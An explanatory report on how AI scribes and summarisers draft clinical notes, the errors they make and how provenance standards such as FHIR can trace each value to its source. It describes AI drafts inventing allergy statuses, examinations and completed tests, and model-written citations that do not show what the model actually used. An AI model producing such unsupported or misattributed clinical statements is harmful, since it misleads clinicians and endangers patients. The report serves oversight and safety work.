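# Traceability and Clinician Oversight of AI-Generated Clinical Reports

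## How AI-generated clinical reports are made and what goes wrong in them

An AI-generated clinical report is a document that an AI system has wholly or partly drafted for a patient's record. A clinician normally reads the draft, corrects it and signs it. From then on, other clinicians, billing staff and other software treat it as the account of what happened. Traceability means being able to work out later where each statement in the report came from and who accepted it. Clinician oversight means that a person checks the report before it counts as part of the record. Both matter more as use grows. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office, cites an American Medical Association finding that the share of surveyed clinicians using AI for documentation or billing codes rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026.

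AI-generated clinical reports come in three main kinds, each based on different source material. An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the visit note. For imaging reports, software either proposes findings from a scan or uses a radiologist's dictated findings to write the "impression", the short conclusion at the end. A discharge or chart summary condenses days or years of documents already in the record. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes one for heart failure patients that works through a fixed set of questions about the disease and links key details to the source documents. Scans and charts normally stay in the hospital's systems, so a reader who doubts a report can check it against them, but a visit note can be checked against the conversation only if somebody kept the recording.

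### From conversation to record

In a hypothetical visit, an 82-year-old with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke, comes in for a check-up. The clinician starts the scribe, which records the conversation. Speech-recognition software turns the recording into a transcript, often with each line tagged to a speaker. The scribe then assembles the prompt, the text given to the language model, from instructions, a note template, the transcript and, in some products, material from the patient's record. The model returns a draft, which the clinician edits and signs, and the text becomes an entry in the record. The scribe can also use the recording to produce referral letters, letters to the patient, clinical codes and suggested tasks, all listed as functions in NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*.

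The example report, drafted from this visit, describes an 82-year-old taking the blood thinner apixaban at 2.5 mg twice daily, with "no known drug allergies" and a creatinine of 1.8 mg/dL. Creatinine is a blood measure of how well the kidneys work. For atrial fibrillation, the US label sets the usual apixaban dose at 5 mg twice daily and halves it for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kg or less, and having a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more. This patient qualifies on age and creatinine. If the true creatinine were 0.8 mg/dL and the patient weighed 75 kg, the reduced dose would be too low and would leave the patient less protected against stroke.

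A report may include a dose that the patient recited from memory, a creatinine value that the software pulled from the laboratory results, and an allergy status even though nobody mentioned allergies. All three statements look equally reliable on the page. To tell them apart, a reader needs the artefacts, meaning anything the process produces on the way to the report.

| Step | Artefacts | Typical holder |
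|---|---|---|
| Recording | Audio, with time, device and user | Scribe vendor or clinic; some products keep none |
| Transcription | Transcript, speaker tags | Scribe vendor |
| Prompting | Instructions, template, model version, data pulled from the record | Scribe vendor; the clinic may hold its own templates |
| Drafting | Unedited draft | Scribe vendor, and the record system if the draft lands there |
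| Editing | The clinician's changes | Whichever system the clinician typed in |
| Signing | Signed note, signer's name, time | Clinic, in a record system that its vendor may host |
| Reuse | Copied text, letters, codes, later AI summaries | Clinic, other providers, insurers, other vendors |

Each step creates log entries, some held in the scribe vendor's systems and some in the record system. The split varies by product and contract, so a clinic has to ask. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells organisations to check whether inputs and outputs are held by the provider or in-house at each stage. GAO notes that some tools may not store recordings or transcripts, which limits independent checks of their accuracy. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, could not get a version identifier from any of the three commercial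 scribes they tested, so they could date their notes but not tell which version of a product had written them.

In the United States, HIPAA (the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996) governs how health plans, claims clearinghouses and providers that bill electronically handle patient data. It also binds their "business associates", the outside firms that handle patient data for them, which normally include a scribe vendor working for a clinic. It covers identifiable health information in any form, including audio. The GDPR (General Data Protection Regulation) has applied across the European Union since 2018. It binds organisations established there that handle personal data, and organisations elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. It covers any information about an identifiable living person and gives health data extra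 protection. The United Kingdom kept its own version, the UK GDPR.

### Kinds of error

An invention is a statement with no basis in the consultation or the chart. Fox and colleagues ran a chest-pain consultation through one scribe. The patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the draft recorded a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead a later doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Two of the three products also recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one of those calls, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't.

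An omission is a relevant fact from the encounter or chart that is missing from the report. One clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the draft included only the advice and not the diagnosis that explained it. A wrong attribution assigns a real fact to the wrong person or thing, as when a draft recorded a grandmother's breast cancer as the mother's. A reversed negation turns a positive statement into a negative one, or the reverse. One patient reported inflamed knees and the examination found swelling and redness, but the draft recorded the patient as denying both.

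The oddest type of error is a retracted plan recorded as done. A clinician proposed a thumb spica (a splint), then immediately chose a wrist brace instead, but the draft read "Thumb spica applied". All eleven findings of this type came from one consultation, so they show that the error happens but not how often. Drafts recording current plans as already carried out were more widespread. For example, one draft listed an ECG (a heart tracing) as performed when the clinic had not yet booked it.

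A retraction could cause an error in the example report that is hard to detect. If the clinician said "let's go down to 2.5, no, stay on 5 until we've repeated the bloods", the draft might keep the 2.5. That dose fits an 82-year-old with a creatinine of 1.8, so a careful reader who checked the draft against the drug label would find nothing wrong. The allergy line is also hard to check. "No known drug allergies" is correct if the patient said so, an invention if nobody asked, and a reversed negation if the patient mentioned a rash after penicillin. Readers can distinguish these cases only by checking the audio or the transcript, because the wording in the report is the same.

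### The three-scribe census

In August 2026 Fox and colleagues published a count of such errors in notes from three AI scribes given the same consultations. They work at Composo, which sells AI evaluation tools, but they used none of its commercial products in the measurement. The test set had 142 consultations: 57 recorded UK primary care consultations with real clinicians and actors as patients, 45 simulated US outpatient visits, and 40 scenarios they wrote themselves, 30 of which deliberately included details that scribes tend to mishandle. Two scribes received replayed audio. The third received transcripts and produced two notes per consultation, using different templates. The scribes produced 565 notes in total, without access to any patient record.

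An AI model then searched every note twelve times and proposed 13,678 candidate errors. Eleven searches each looked for a specific kind of error, and one looked for anything else. The model's importance filter cut the candidates to 5,898. Two models from different developers tried to refute each remaining candidate using the full note and transcript, with a third model to break ties, and 618 findings remained. Of the 565 notes, 177 had at least one of these findings, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0 to 35.6).

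The 618 are findings and not separate errors, because different searches could flag the same mistake. The team puts the number of distinct errors at about 265. Inventions and wrong statements together outnumbered omissions, which made up 23.1% of findings. Of the 17 groups into which software sorted the findings, seven drew on ten or more consultations:

| Group of findings | Findings | Consultations | Scribes affected |
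|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy status and medication list | 111 | 33 | A, B, C |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | A, B, C |
| Stated diagnosis dropped | 53 | 22 | A |
| "Yesterday" and the like turned into calendar dates | 44 | 17 | B, C |
| Patient's history written up as an examination | 42 | 10 | B, C |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | 11 | A, B, C |
| Symptom details invented or reversed | 28 | 12 | B, C |

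The top row is the worrying one for the example report. One draft in that group halved a paracetamol dose, and another replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned.

In a hospital, a scribe connected to the record would already have the patient's name and the date of the visit. Without the invented identities and dates, the rate falls to 24.8%. The pooled figure also depends heavily on the mix of consultations, since 43.4% of notes from the UK recordings had a finding, compared with 18.3% from the scenarios with planted traps. The team counted errors in unedited drafts and did not measure how many a signing clinician would catch. It also had no human-written notes to put through the same process.

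Two clinicians checked samples without knowing which items the models had upheld. A physician on the team agreed with 20 of 21 upheld findings, and an outside clinician agreed with 12 of 12. They also judged all 13 rejected candidates mixed into their samples to be genuine. Either the models rejected many real errors or clinicians tend to accept whatever someone flags for them, but the samples are too small to tell which.

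### Why the instruction moved the count

In a second experiment, the team had one model review all 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes under two different instructions, keeping the evidence and settings the same. The model upheld 121 candidates (9.3%) under the strict instruction and 1,023 (79.0%) under the lenient one.

Under the strict instruction, the model had to reject a candidate error if it could defend the note in any way, such as by calling the point a paraphrase, a reasonable clinical inference, a documentation habit or clinically immaterial. It also had to reject when unsure. Under the lenient instruction, the model had to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the point corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. Most candidates fall between those two thresholds. Suppose the patient in the example visit mentioned bruising more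 easily and the draft left it out. A strict reviewer could defend the omission because mild bruising is common on a blood thinner, but a clinician about to sign the note would probably want it included.

The pattern across error types fits this explanation. In the full census, the strict panel upheld 32.2% of candidate errors involving a wrong dose or measurement, which reviewers can check against the transcript. It upheld 6.1% of candidate omissions, where reviewers must first decide what belonged in the note. In the experiment, the share upheld changed most for text under the wrong heading, from 4.3% under the panel to 88.5% under the lenient instruction. The lenient review also kept every candidate the panel had kept, so the two standards differed only in how readily they counted something as an error.

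The strict panel found errors in 27.8% of the sampled notes and the lenient reviewer in 96.5%. Neither figure is the true rate, but the lenient reviewer's question is much closer to what a clinician has to decide before signing, so "one note in three" is a poor guide to how many drafts need correcting. A vendor's error rate is nearly meaningless without the instruction its reviewers followed. So are comparisons between published audits, in which omissions range from 54% to 86% of all errors, unless the audits' instructions are known.

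### Human notes, and a count by sentence

Human notes contain errors too, so the census cannot show whether AI scribes make records worse. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a direct comparison by the Veterans Health Administration, which runs health care for former US service members. Its researchers gave recordings of five standardised primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers, including physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The human notes scored higher in all five cases.

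The gap between human and AI notes varied a lot between visits. epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) reports average scores out of 50 of 43.8 for humans and 20.3 for AI in a back-pain visit with background noise, 42.2 and 34.8 for chest pain, and 38.4 and 32.8 for a heart failure follow-up. The humans scored well on the back-pain visit even though they listened to the same noisy recording as the AI.

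These results call for caution because the humans were not writing between patients in a busy clinic and the raters saw unedited AI drafts, according to the trade publication Federal Practitioner. There is also doubt about the scoring scale. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which two ratings of the same emergency department notes on the original version of the scale barely correlated (0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement). But random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between humans and AI, and would be unlikely to put humans ahead five times out of five. The finding that humans scored higher therefore looks sound, though the exact scores look less reliable.

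*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower-sounding figure, counted by sentence. The study produced 450 notes by running 25 consultation transcripts through 18 experimental set-ups. Fifty doctors checked the notes, two per note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained an invention. The notes wrongly left out 1,712 (3.45%) of the 49,590 transcript sentences. The reviewers rated 44% of the inventions and 16.7% of the omissions as major, meaning that they could change diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

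Across the 450 notes, those small percentages amount to almost four omissions per note and about two inventions for every five notes, one of them major. The team was testing prompts for its own product on a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the rates are dated, but the 2026 census found the same kinds of error in current products.

Changing the prompt can change how many errors a note contains. With the same model and the same 25 transcripts, a rewritten prompt cut major omissions from 24 to 10 and major inventions from 4 to 1. A version that extracted a list of facts before writing the note, which sounds safer, produced 47 major omissions and 25 major inventions. Anyone trying to explain a bad note therefore needs the prompt as well as the transcript. For example, one of the two best set-ups included the instruction "Always document if drug allergies are present or not", alongside an instruction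 to include only what the transcript contained. If nobody mentions allergies, a model could satisfy the first instruction by writing "no known drug allergies", though this is a guess about how such a line might arise.

### How an error spreads

*AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) describes how text from a signed note is copied into later notes, summarised in referrals, used by coders for billing, and fed into other AI tools. The paper makes its argument without data of its own, but copying between notes is well documented.

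Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, studied 60,127 progress notes from one intensive care unit between 2017 and 2022. Half the text in notes by resident doctors was copied from elsewhere in the chart. A reviewer compared the copied passages in 173 of those notes with orders, medication records and imaging reports, and found 521 errors in 149 notes. Almost half the notes contained text from another author. Some of the errors were statements that had been correct when first written but were out of date in the later notes they were copied into. Only these out-of-date statements became more common as the share of copied text rose, so copying cannot explain all 521 errors.

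Scribes can also pass on errors made before the note is drafted, such as an interpreter's. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes a test of two products on simulated visits with an interpreter who made 20 errors. With one product, 11 of the errors reached the note, and with the other, 12 did. Errors in relaying the patient's words got through far more often (8 of 10 with the first product and 10 of 10 with the second) than errors in relaying the clinician's (3 of 10 and 2 of 10). This is probably because the clinician's original words were on the recording in the language of the note, while the patient's meaning reached the note only through the interpreter.

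Each further summary also shortens the text. *A prebill control plane for record integrity* warns that qualifiers about timing and uncertainty can disappear when AI compresses a record. It also cites an inpatient comparison in which AI-written discharge narratives contained more errors than those written by physicians. In the example report, "creatinine 1.8, up from 1.2 last month" could shrink to "creatinine 1.8", and a sudden decline in kidney function would then look like a stable condition.

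The statement "no known drug allergies" can cause harm even when it is copied without being shortened. If nobody asked the patient about allergies and the clinician signs the note anyway, a discharge summary drafted from that note will probably repeat the statement. A pharmacist who compares the two documents will find that they agree, although neither is based on an answer from the patient.

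## Provenance: recording where each value in a report came from

A provenance record lists the sources, process and people involved in producing a piece of content. If a pharmacist finds the same allergy line in a discharge summary and a visit note, the record would show that the line in the summary came from the note, and that the line in the note has no recorded source.

The general vocabulary comes from PROV, a model that the World Wide Web Consortium, the web's main standards body, published in 2013. It describes a thing's history in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed features, such as one version of a document. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or generates entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. In the example visit, the entities are the transcript,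 the laboratory result, the draft and the signed note; the activities are drafting and editing; and the agents are the scribe and the clinician. Drafting used the transcript and the laboratory result to generate the draft, and the signed note derives from the draft.

Because a PROV entity has fixed aspects, a corrected laboratory result is a new entity. Suppose the laboratory reported a creatinine of 1.8 mg/dL and corrected it to 0.8 an hour after the clinician signed the note. The note still derives from the old result. A link to "the creatinine result" would now open on 0.8, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that the scribe had misread it.

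### Labels, citations and explanations

An AI label shows that AI produced or changed some content, but not how. The example report would carry the same label whether the model had copied the creatinine correctly or made it up. If a clinic drafts every note with an AI scribe, every note carries the label, so it doesn't help anyone choose which notes to check.

A literature citation supports a general claim. A link to the US drug label supports the rule for halving the apixaban dose, but it doesn't show that this patient's creatinine is 1.8. A cited document can also be one of the model's inputs. If the scribe put the drug label into the prompt, the label belongs in the provenance record too.

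A model's explanation of its reasoning is text it generates about its own output. Its explanation for a 2.5 mg dose might be that the patient is over 80 with poor kidney function. That is a good reason for the dose, but it may be unrelated to how the number got into the draft. The provenance record should instead come from the software around the model, which records what it put into the prompt. Some designs have the model cite the transcript line behind each statement. Those citations are also generated text, and the provenance record should mark them as such.

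### Four levels of detail

The three facts in the example report's single sentence may come from three different sources. Provenance for the whole sentence would list all three sources without showing which fact came from which. Per-value provenance would show this by attaching a separate record to each fact.

| Level | A question it can answer | Entries per note |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Which product, model and prompt produced this note? | 1 |
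| Section | Did the medication section come from the chart or the conversation? | About 6 |
| Sentence | Which parts of the conversation or chart lie behind this statement? | About 29 |
| Value | Which laboratory result is this 1.8, and how old is it? | Perhaps 50 to 100 |

The sentence figure is the average length of the notes that Asgari and colleagues tested. The section and value figures are rough guesses. If each entry takes two kilobytes, also a guess, a hundred entries take 200 kilobytes. Fifteen minutes of speech compressed to 32 kilobits per second takes 3.6 megabytes, so a clinic that can afford to store recordings can also afford per-value provenance storage. The main expense is making the links and keeping them working. The scribe has to capture each link while it drafts, and the clinic has to keep whatever the link leads to, because a link to the fourth minute of a recording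 is useless once the vendor has deleted the recording.

### How FHIR stores provenance

HL7 International, a standards organisation for health data, publishes FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a format that divides a patient's record into small structured units called resources, such as a laboratory result or a prescription. *AI use Transparency in Healthcare* (2025), a blog post from inside HL7's project on AI, explains that FHIR has a Provenance resource, which adapts PROV to this format. Its "target" field points to the resource whose origin it describes. Other fields record the time, the activity, the agents and the entities the activity used.

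A note contains no link to its own provenance, so software that opens the note has to search for a Provenance resource that names the note as its target. Developers at an HL7 testing event complained that this made provenance hard to work with.

HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* is a guide to using these resources when AI has produced or changed health data. Its AI label is the code AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted"), placed in the security-label field at the top of a resource. In FHIR, security labels also cover integrity, meaning how far a reader can trust the data. Every type of resource has this field in the same place, so software can check it without first identifying the resource type. The guide also allows extra labels on single fields, or "elements", alongside the one at the top. A diagnostic report can then show that AI produced only its conclusion, and a medication-checking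 program could ignore the conclusion but still use the rest.

An AI provenance record lists the AI system as an agent. A Device resource, the type FHIR uses for both equipment and software, gives the system's manufacturer, name and version. A human reviewer is another agent, and the prompt and each piece of patient data supplied to the model are entities. The record can also cover a single element of a resource. In one of the guide's examples, the record covers a care plan and only the interpretation in a laboratory result, and it lists an AI as author and a human as verifier.

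The guide separates provenance from an audit log, the time-ordered record of what systems and users did. In HL7's example, the log records that the AI searched the patient's full history, while the provenance record lists only the information that the AI judged relevant and used. Such a list is less reliable when the AI is a language model, because the model processes its whole prompt and it is hard to tell which parts shaped the answer. Listing everything in the prompt makes the record longer but is safer than relying on the model's own selection.

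Under the guide, a clinic that deploys a new model or prompt describes the new configuration as a Device, so that staff can later find everything the old one produced. This depends on vendors supplying version identifiers. None of the three scribes in the census by Fox and colleagues came with one, so the most useful field in the Device entry would have been blank.

A Device entry can also link to a model card, a document describing a model's maker, training data and limits. The card is the same for every note the model writes, so it is more useful to a hospital choosing a product than to a clinician who doubts a creatinine value. American hospitals may soon find this information harder to get. Since January 2025, federally certified record software has had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool it offers, such as a sepsis alert. A rule finalised in October 2026 ends that duty on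 28 December. The regulator reasoned that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The essay replies that the cards were mainly for governance, purchasing and safety teams, who will now have to ask for the same facts in their contracts.

### Why the label is mandatory and provenance is optional

The version of the guide that HL7 put to a ballot in January 2026 let implementers use the label, a provenance record, or both. HL7 has since made the label compulsory on any resource that AI has influenced in any way, but the provenance record is still optional.

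The argument for a compulsory label is that the pointer runs only one way, so without a label, software would have to search for provenance on every resource it opened. An empty result could mean either that no AI was involved or that nobody had recorded its use. Health Samurai's *AI Transparency on FHIR walkthrough* (2026) reports that John Moehrke, a co-chair of HL7's security working group, made this argument at a meeting in August. He also conceded that software looking for provenance is probably a special case anyway. On HL7's discussion forum, almost everyone who responded wanted the label required.

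The main reason for leaving provenance optional is the amount of data it adds. HL7's ballot text calls the fullest form of documentation "very verbose" and suggests that it may not be justified once a new model is established. Even supporters of detailed provenance worry about the size of the data. At the August meeting, one participant described a team that stored the exact source passage on each extracted resource. Sam Schifman, who works on the guide, objected that such links belong in the Provenance resource. Otherwise, every system that receives the data has to carry them, whether or not it needs them.

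But the label is not enough for a recall. Suppose a vendor discovers that a prompt update in March made its scribe write "no known drug allergies" whenever nobody mentioned allergies. Searching by label would return every AI-drafted note the clinic holds, while searching by prompt would return only the notes that used the faulty one, provided that someone had recorded the provenance and stored the prompt as a shared document. If each provenance record contains its own copy of the prompt, staff have to open the records to find it. Any clinic that relies on a scribe should want to be able to trace a faulty model or input. HL7 acknowledges that this depends on provenance, but leaves it to organisations that want this ability to require provenance themselves.

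Implementation may also take less work than the ballot text implies. Malte Sussdorff, an engineer at the German firm cognovis, has the guide running in two practices with about ten doctors. Sussdorff estimated the work at about an hour of planning with an AI coding agent and a day of implementation. This is one developer's account of one small product, and a hospital with dozens of connected systems would need much longer. The practices had been recording provenance without the label, and Sussdorff decided during the meeting to add it. The planned display shows an "AI assisted" mark beside each field that AI touched, and clicking the mark opens the provenance.

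The compulsory label doesn't show whether a clinician reviewed the content. The project had earlier distinguished content that AI wrote alone, content that AI suggested and a human approved, and content that a human wrote with AI help. The ballot text included experimental codes for finer distinctions of this sort, but HL7 has since removed them, so readers have to check the optional provenance record for information about human review. The label is also only a declaration by the system that produced the data. HL7 puts detecting AI involvement outside the guide's scope, so a missing label is informative only if that system follows the guide.

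The text was not final in August 2026, when its editors were still working through ballot comments and did not rule out another ballot. They aimed to release it as a "standard for trial use", HL7's term for a specification that developers can adopt while it may still change. A working copy from late October or later is labelled version "1.0.0 - STU 1" but also carries a notice that it is not an authorised publication, so the label does not establish that HL7 has formally released the guide. A contract that refers to the guide should therefore name a dated version.

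### The example report, field by field

A visit note usually enters a FHIR system as one document with all its prose in a single field. Element-level provenance cannot reach the "1.8" inside that prose. To use it, the scribe would also have to store the creatinine, the dose and the allergy status as separate structured resources, or keep its own map from each phrase to its source. Either way, the record would need roughly these fields:

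| Field | Creatinine 1.8 mg/dL | Apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily | "No known drug allergies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Laboratory result, with identifier and version | Medication-list entry, or transcript passage and speaker | Question and answer in the transcript, allergy-list entry, or none |
| Time of the fact | When staff drew the blood | When a prescriber wrote the order, or when someone said the words | When someone last asked |
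| Original form | 159 µmol/L | "Two and a half, morning and night" | The patient's words, or nothing |
| Change on the way | Divided by 88.4 and rounded | Words turned into a drug, a figure and a unit | None, or silence turned into a negative |
| Confirmation | Who checked it, when, and against what | Same | Same |

The creatinine is the easiest of the three because it already exists as a structured result. The record should include the time of the blood draw, not just the import, since a scribe can import a month-old result today. It should also include the conversion if the laboratory reports in micromoles per litre, as European laboratories commonly do. For example, an original result of 129 µmol/L equals 1.46 mg/dL, just below the 1.5 mg/dL at which creatinine counts towards halving the apixaban dose. Rounded to one decimal place, it becomes 1.5 and appears to meet the condition. For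 an 82-year-old who weighs 75 kg, the rounding alone would change the recommended dose from 5 mg to 2.5 mg. A clinician could trace the change to rounding only if the report recorded the original value and the conversion.

The meaning of a dose in the report depends on its source. An entry in the medication list shows what someone prescribed, the patient's words show what the patient reports taking, and the clinician's words may describe a plan for next week. A dose of 2.5 mg could be correct as one of these and wrong as the others. If the source is a passage of transcript, the record also has to specify where the passage starts and ends. In the retraction from the example visit, a passage that ended after "let's go down to 2.5" would leave out the words that cancelled the change, so the dose would be wrong even though it was linked to real words in the transcript.

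A transcript is itself AI output, so if the patient said "five" and the note gives a dose of 2.5, the error could have come from either the speech recognition or the drafting model. At the August meeting, Gino Canessa, an engineer at Microsoft, pointed out that such a chain needs a separate provenance record for each AI step. The guide does not yet cover how to link these records. The two German practices handle this by saving the transcript as a separate resource with its own provenance before passing it to the next model, so an investigator can see which step introduced the error.

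"No known drug allergies" may have no source. If the clinician asked and the patient said no, the record can point to that exchange. If nobody raised the subject, there is no single passage to point to, because only the entire transcript can show that it never came up. An accurate record would show that the software searched the transcript and chart, found no mention of allergies, and filled the line because a template or prompt required one. It would be better for the note itself to read "allergies not discussed". FHIR already has separate codes for the two cases, so an empty list can carry the reason "nil known" or "not asked". A scribe that changes "not asked" to "nil known" adds an unsupported clinical fact to the note.

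### What kind of evidence a value is

Two values can both have complete provenance and still deserve different amounts of trust. An imported measurement is a value that software copied from a structured field in another system, such as a creatinine from the laboratory system. An AI-extracted value is one that a model read from speech, prose or a scanned page. The same creatinine would be AI-extracted if a model read it from an outside laboratory's PDF. An inferred value appears in no source because a model or program worked it out from other facts, such as "impaired kidney function" from a creatinine of 1.8, or an allergy status from the absence of any mention of allergies. A human-entered value is one that somebody typed, such as the patient's weight. A human-confirmed value is one that a named person has checked against something.

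Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026), who work for the Dubai company Xylemed, apply similar distinctions to imaging in *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting*. They propose a design but report no clinical results. Each structured item in a report would record its source, time, software version where relevant, and review status. In their example, the sentence "Stable 7 mm solid right upper lobe pulmonary nodule compared with the prior CT" would be linked to the current measurement, image 142 in the third series of the new scan, the matching image in the previous scan, and an identifier that follows the same nodule across scans. A reader could then open both images to check whether the nodule is stable.

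The design uses DICOM Structured Reporting, the part of the DICOM medical imaging standard that stores findings as a tree of coded items instead of prose. A measurement can have an "inferred from" link to the image region it is based on, and the observer can be a person or a device. The TID 1500 template specifies how to group measurements and track a lesion over time. The images and measurements stay in DICOM, while FHIR carries the report and key values to the rest of the hospital. Kazemzadeh and Naderi want developers to test that the DICOM and FHIR copies agree on value, unit, body site, evidence and review status, since an export can lose any of these.

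Their sample record also shows how confirming a value can obscure its origin. It gives the source of the nodule's size as a "radiologist confirmed measurement", which leaves open whether the radiologist or a program made the measurement. The entry for the nodule's outline, "AI generated, reviewed", is better because it records both the origin and the review. Confirmation happens after a value is produced, so it needs its own field. The sample is a simplified illustration, but it names the reviewer only as "radiologist" and gives no version for the AI that drew the outline. A hospital that copied this format could not trace which radiologist did the review or which version of the AI was used.

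Negative findings are hard to trace in radiology too. "No pleural effusion" has no measurement or outline to link to, so the design accepts template logic, human review and consistency checks instead. That is reasonable for a scan, because a radiologist can look at the images again. It would be a poor rule for allergies, because if nobody asked the patient about them, a statement that there are none would rest only on a template default. Recording that default as provenance would make an unsupported statement look documented.

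Inferred values could also carry a degree of certainty, and HL7 added an optional field for this after the ballot. But a model's certainty score is also AI output, and it cannot replace the list of facts behind the inference.

### Editing, copying and export

Suppose the clinician notices the retraction and changes 2.5 mg to 5 mg before signing. The old provenance no longer applies, because the clinician entered the new figure. In FHIR, saving an edited resource creates a new version, and the record system has to write new provenance for it. A system that ties links to positions in the text could leave the 5 mg linked to a passage about 2.5 mg, which is worse than having no link. The note keeps its AI label, since AI wrote other parts of it, but a label on the dose alone should come off.

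Copying does more damage because it is so common. Resident doctors had copied half the text in the intensive care notes that Grattan and colleagues studied. An ordinary copy and paste moves the text without its provenance links, so Monday's creatinine can appear in Thursday's note with no draw time and be mistaken for Thursday's result. The AI label can be lost in the same way. If a doctor pastes a paragraph from an AI-drafted note into one typed by hand, the record system may have no record that AI wrote it, and the guide relies on that system to declare it. Software could treat a paste within the same record system as an event and carry the provenance across, and FHIR has a "quotation" role for content repeated from another source. Text from outside the system would still arrive without provenance.

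When a report is exported as a PDF, its FHIR labels and provenance are lost unless the software prints or embeds them. The receiving clinic may then use AI to turn the PDF back into structured data, as in the guide's laboratory report example. Every resource the AI creates gets the AI label, and its provenance points to the PDF. A creatinine value that the first hospital had labeled as an imported measurement would therefore appear in the clinic's records as AI-extracted, with no provenance from before the PDF. Printing the draw time and original unit beside the number would preserve the two most important facts.

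Sending the data from one FHIR system to another works better, though more reliably for labels than for provenance. The label travels inside the resource, while provenance is a separate resource that the sender has to include or the receiver has to request. The guide does not yet support HL7's older document and message formats, CDA and version 2, as HL7 noted in the ballot version. In the United States, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the October rule that ended the 31-fact duty, also removes certification requirements based on older formats, and ONC plans to base future requirements on FHIR. That should narrow the gap over time, but using FHIR does not oblige anyone to record provenance.

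Even a complete FHIR transfer may include links that the receiving hospital cannot open, because they lead to a laboratory system or a scribe vendor's transcript on the sending side. Facts that a later reader will need must therefore be included as data in the provenance record or written in the note. For example, the surest way for the sending clinic to tell a pharmacist elsewhere that nobody asked about allergies is to write that in the note.

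## What a source link proves about a value, and what it does not

When every value in a report has a source link, it is tempting to trust the whole report. That trust is justified only if five things are true:

1. Each value has a link that opens.
2. The link leads to what the system used.
3. The source supports the statement.
4. The source is correct and current.
5. The report leaves out nothing relevant.

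Software can easily confirm that a link opens. The other conditions are harder to check, and the example report can fail on any of the five.

### How the example report can fail

If nobody mentioned allergies, "no known drug allergies" has nothing to link to. A product that requires a link for every value has to delete the line or link it to whatever is available, such as an allergy list that nobody has updated for years. A visible gap would be better because it would prompt the clinician to ask.

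The dose could be linked to the wrong source. Suppose the model took "2.5" from the clinician's retracted suggestion, and an old medication list from another clinic also includes apixaban 2.5 mg. Software that looks for a source after the model has written the note could find that list and link to it. The clinician would open the link, see the same dose and take it as confirmation.

Even the right passage may not support the statement. The clinician's full sentence kept the patient on 5 mg, so it contradicts a note that gives the dose as 2.5 mg. Other sources are on the right subject but don't contain the claim. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about rare neuromuscular diseases from a database of facts, each linked to a paper in PubMed, the US index of medical research. All 203 papers the system cited were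 real and in the right field. But when an AI model compared 200 of the system's claims with the cited papers' abstracts, only 53% followed directly from them. The paper's headline figure of 99% support includes every claim that the abstract did not contradict.

The creatinine of 1.8 could have a correct link and still mislead. Suppose the laboratory measured it five months ago, when the patient was dehydrated, and the level has since fallen to 1.1. The link opens the right patient's result, and the number and unit match. But a patient who weighs 75 kg now meets only the age condition for the reduced apixaban dose, so 2.5 mg is too low. Only the date of the blood draw would reveal the problem. Timing errors are common in AI summaries. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) lists wrong dates and wrong sequences of events among its three main categories of error.

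A source can also be wrong from the start, especially if AI wrote it. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) used records of 300 hospital admissions from before AI drafting. One model rewrote a passage in a patient's notes, adding a diagnosis as an unconfirmed possibility, and another model then summarised the stay. The added diagnosis reappeared in about 25% of summaries when it was one that commonly accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16% when it was not. Across five other summarising models, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%.

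The summaries almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility, but even a possible diagnosis can do harm. A clinician on the team judged 14 of 24 sampled additions to be unsupported. Seven of the 14 reappeared in the summaries, and the clinician thought five of those were likely to cause unnecessary tests or change the patient's care. In these cases, a link from the summary would correctly identify the earlier note as the source, but the mistake is in that note.

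Finally, checking the links will not show a clinician what the report leaves out. Suppose the patient mentioned taking ibuprofen most days for a sore knee, and the draft omitted it. Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding for someone on apixaban, so the next clinician needs to know. Every value in the report could still have a correct link.

### Links made before and after the text

Software can create source links in two ways. It can fix each value and its source first and then build the text around them, or it can look for a source for each statement after a model has written the text.

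*Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) used the second approach on medical notes. GPT-4 summarised a note in plain language, split the summary into short claims, then matched each claim to a passage in the note. Clinicians checked 159 of these links and found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong. A correct link of this kind shows that a matching passage exists, but not that the model used it. This is how the old medication list could come to support the retracted dose.

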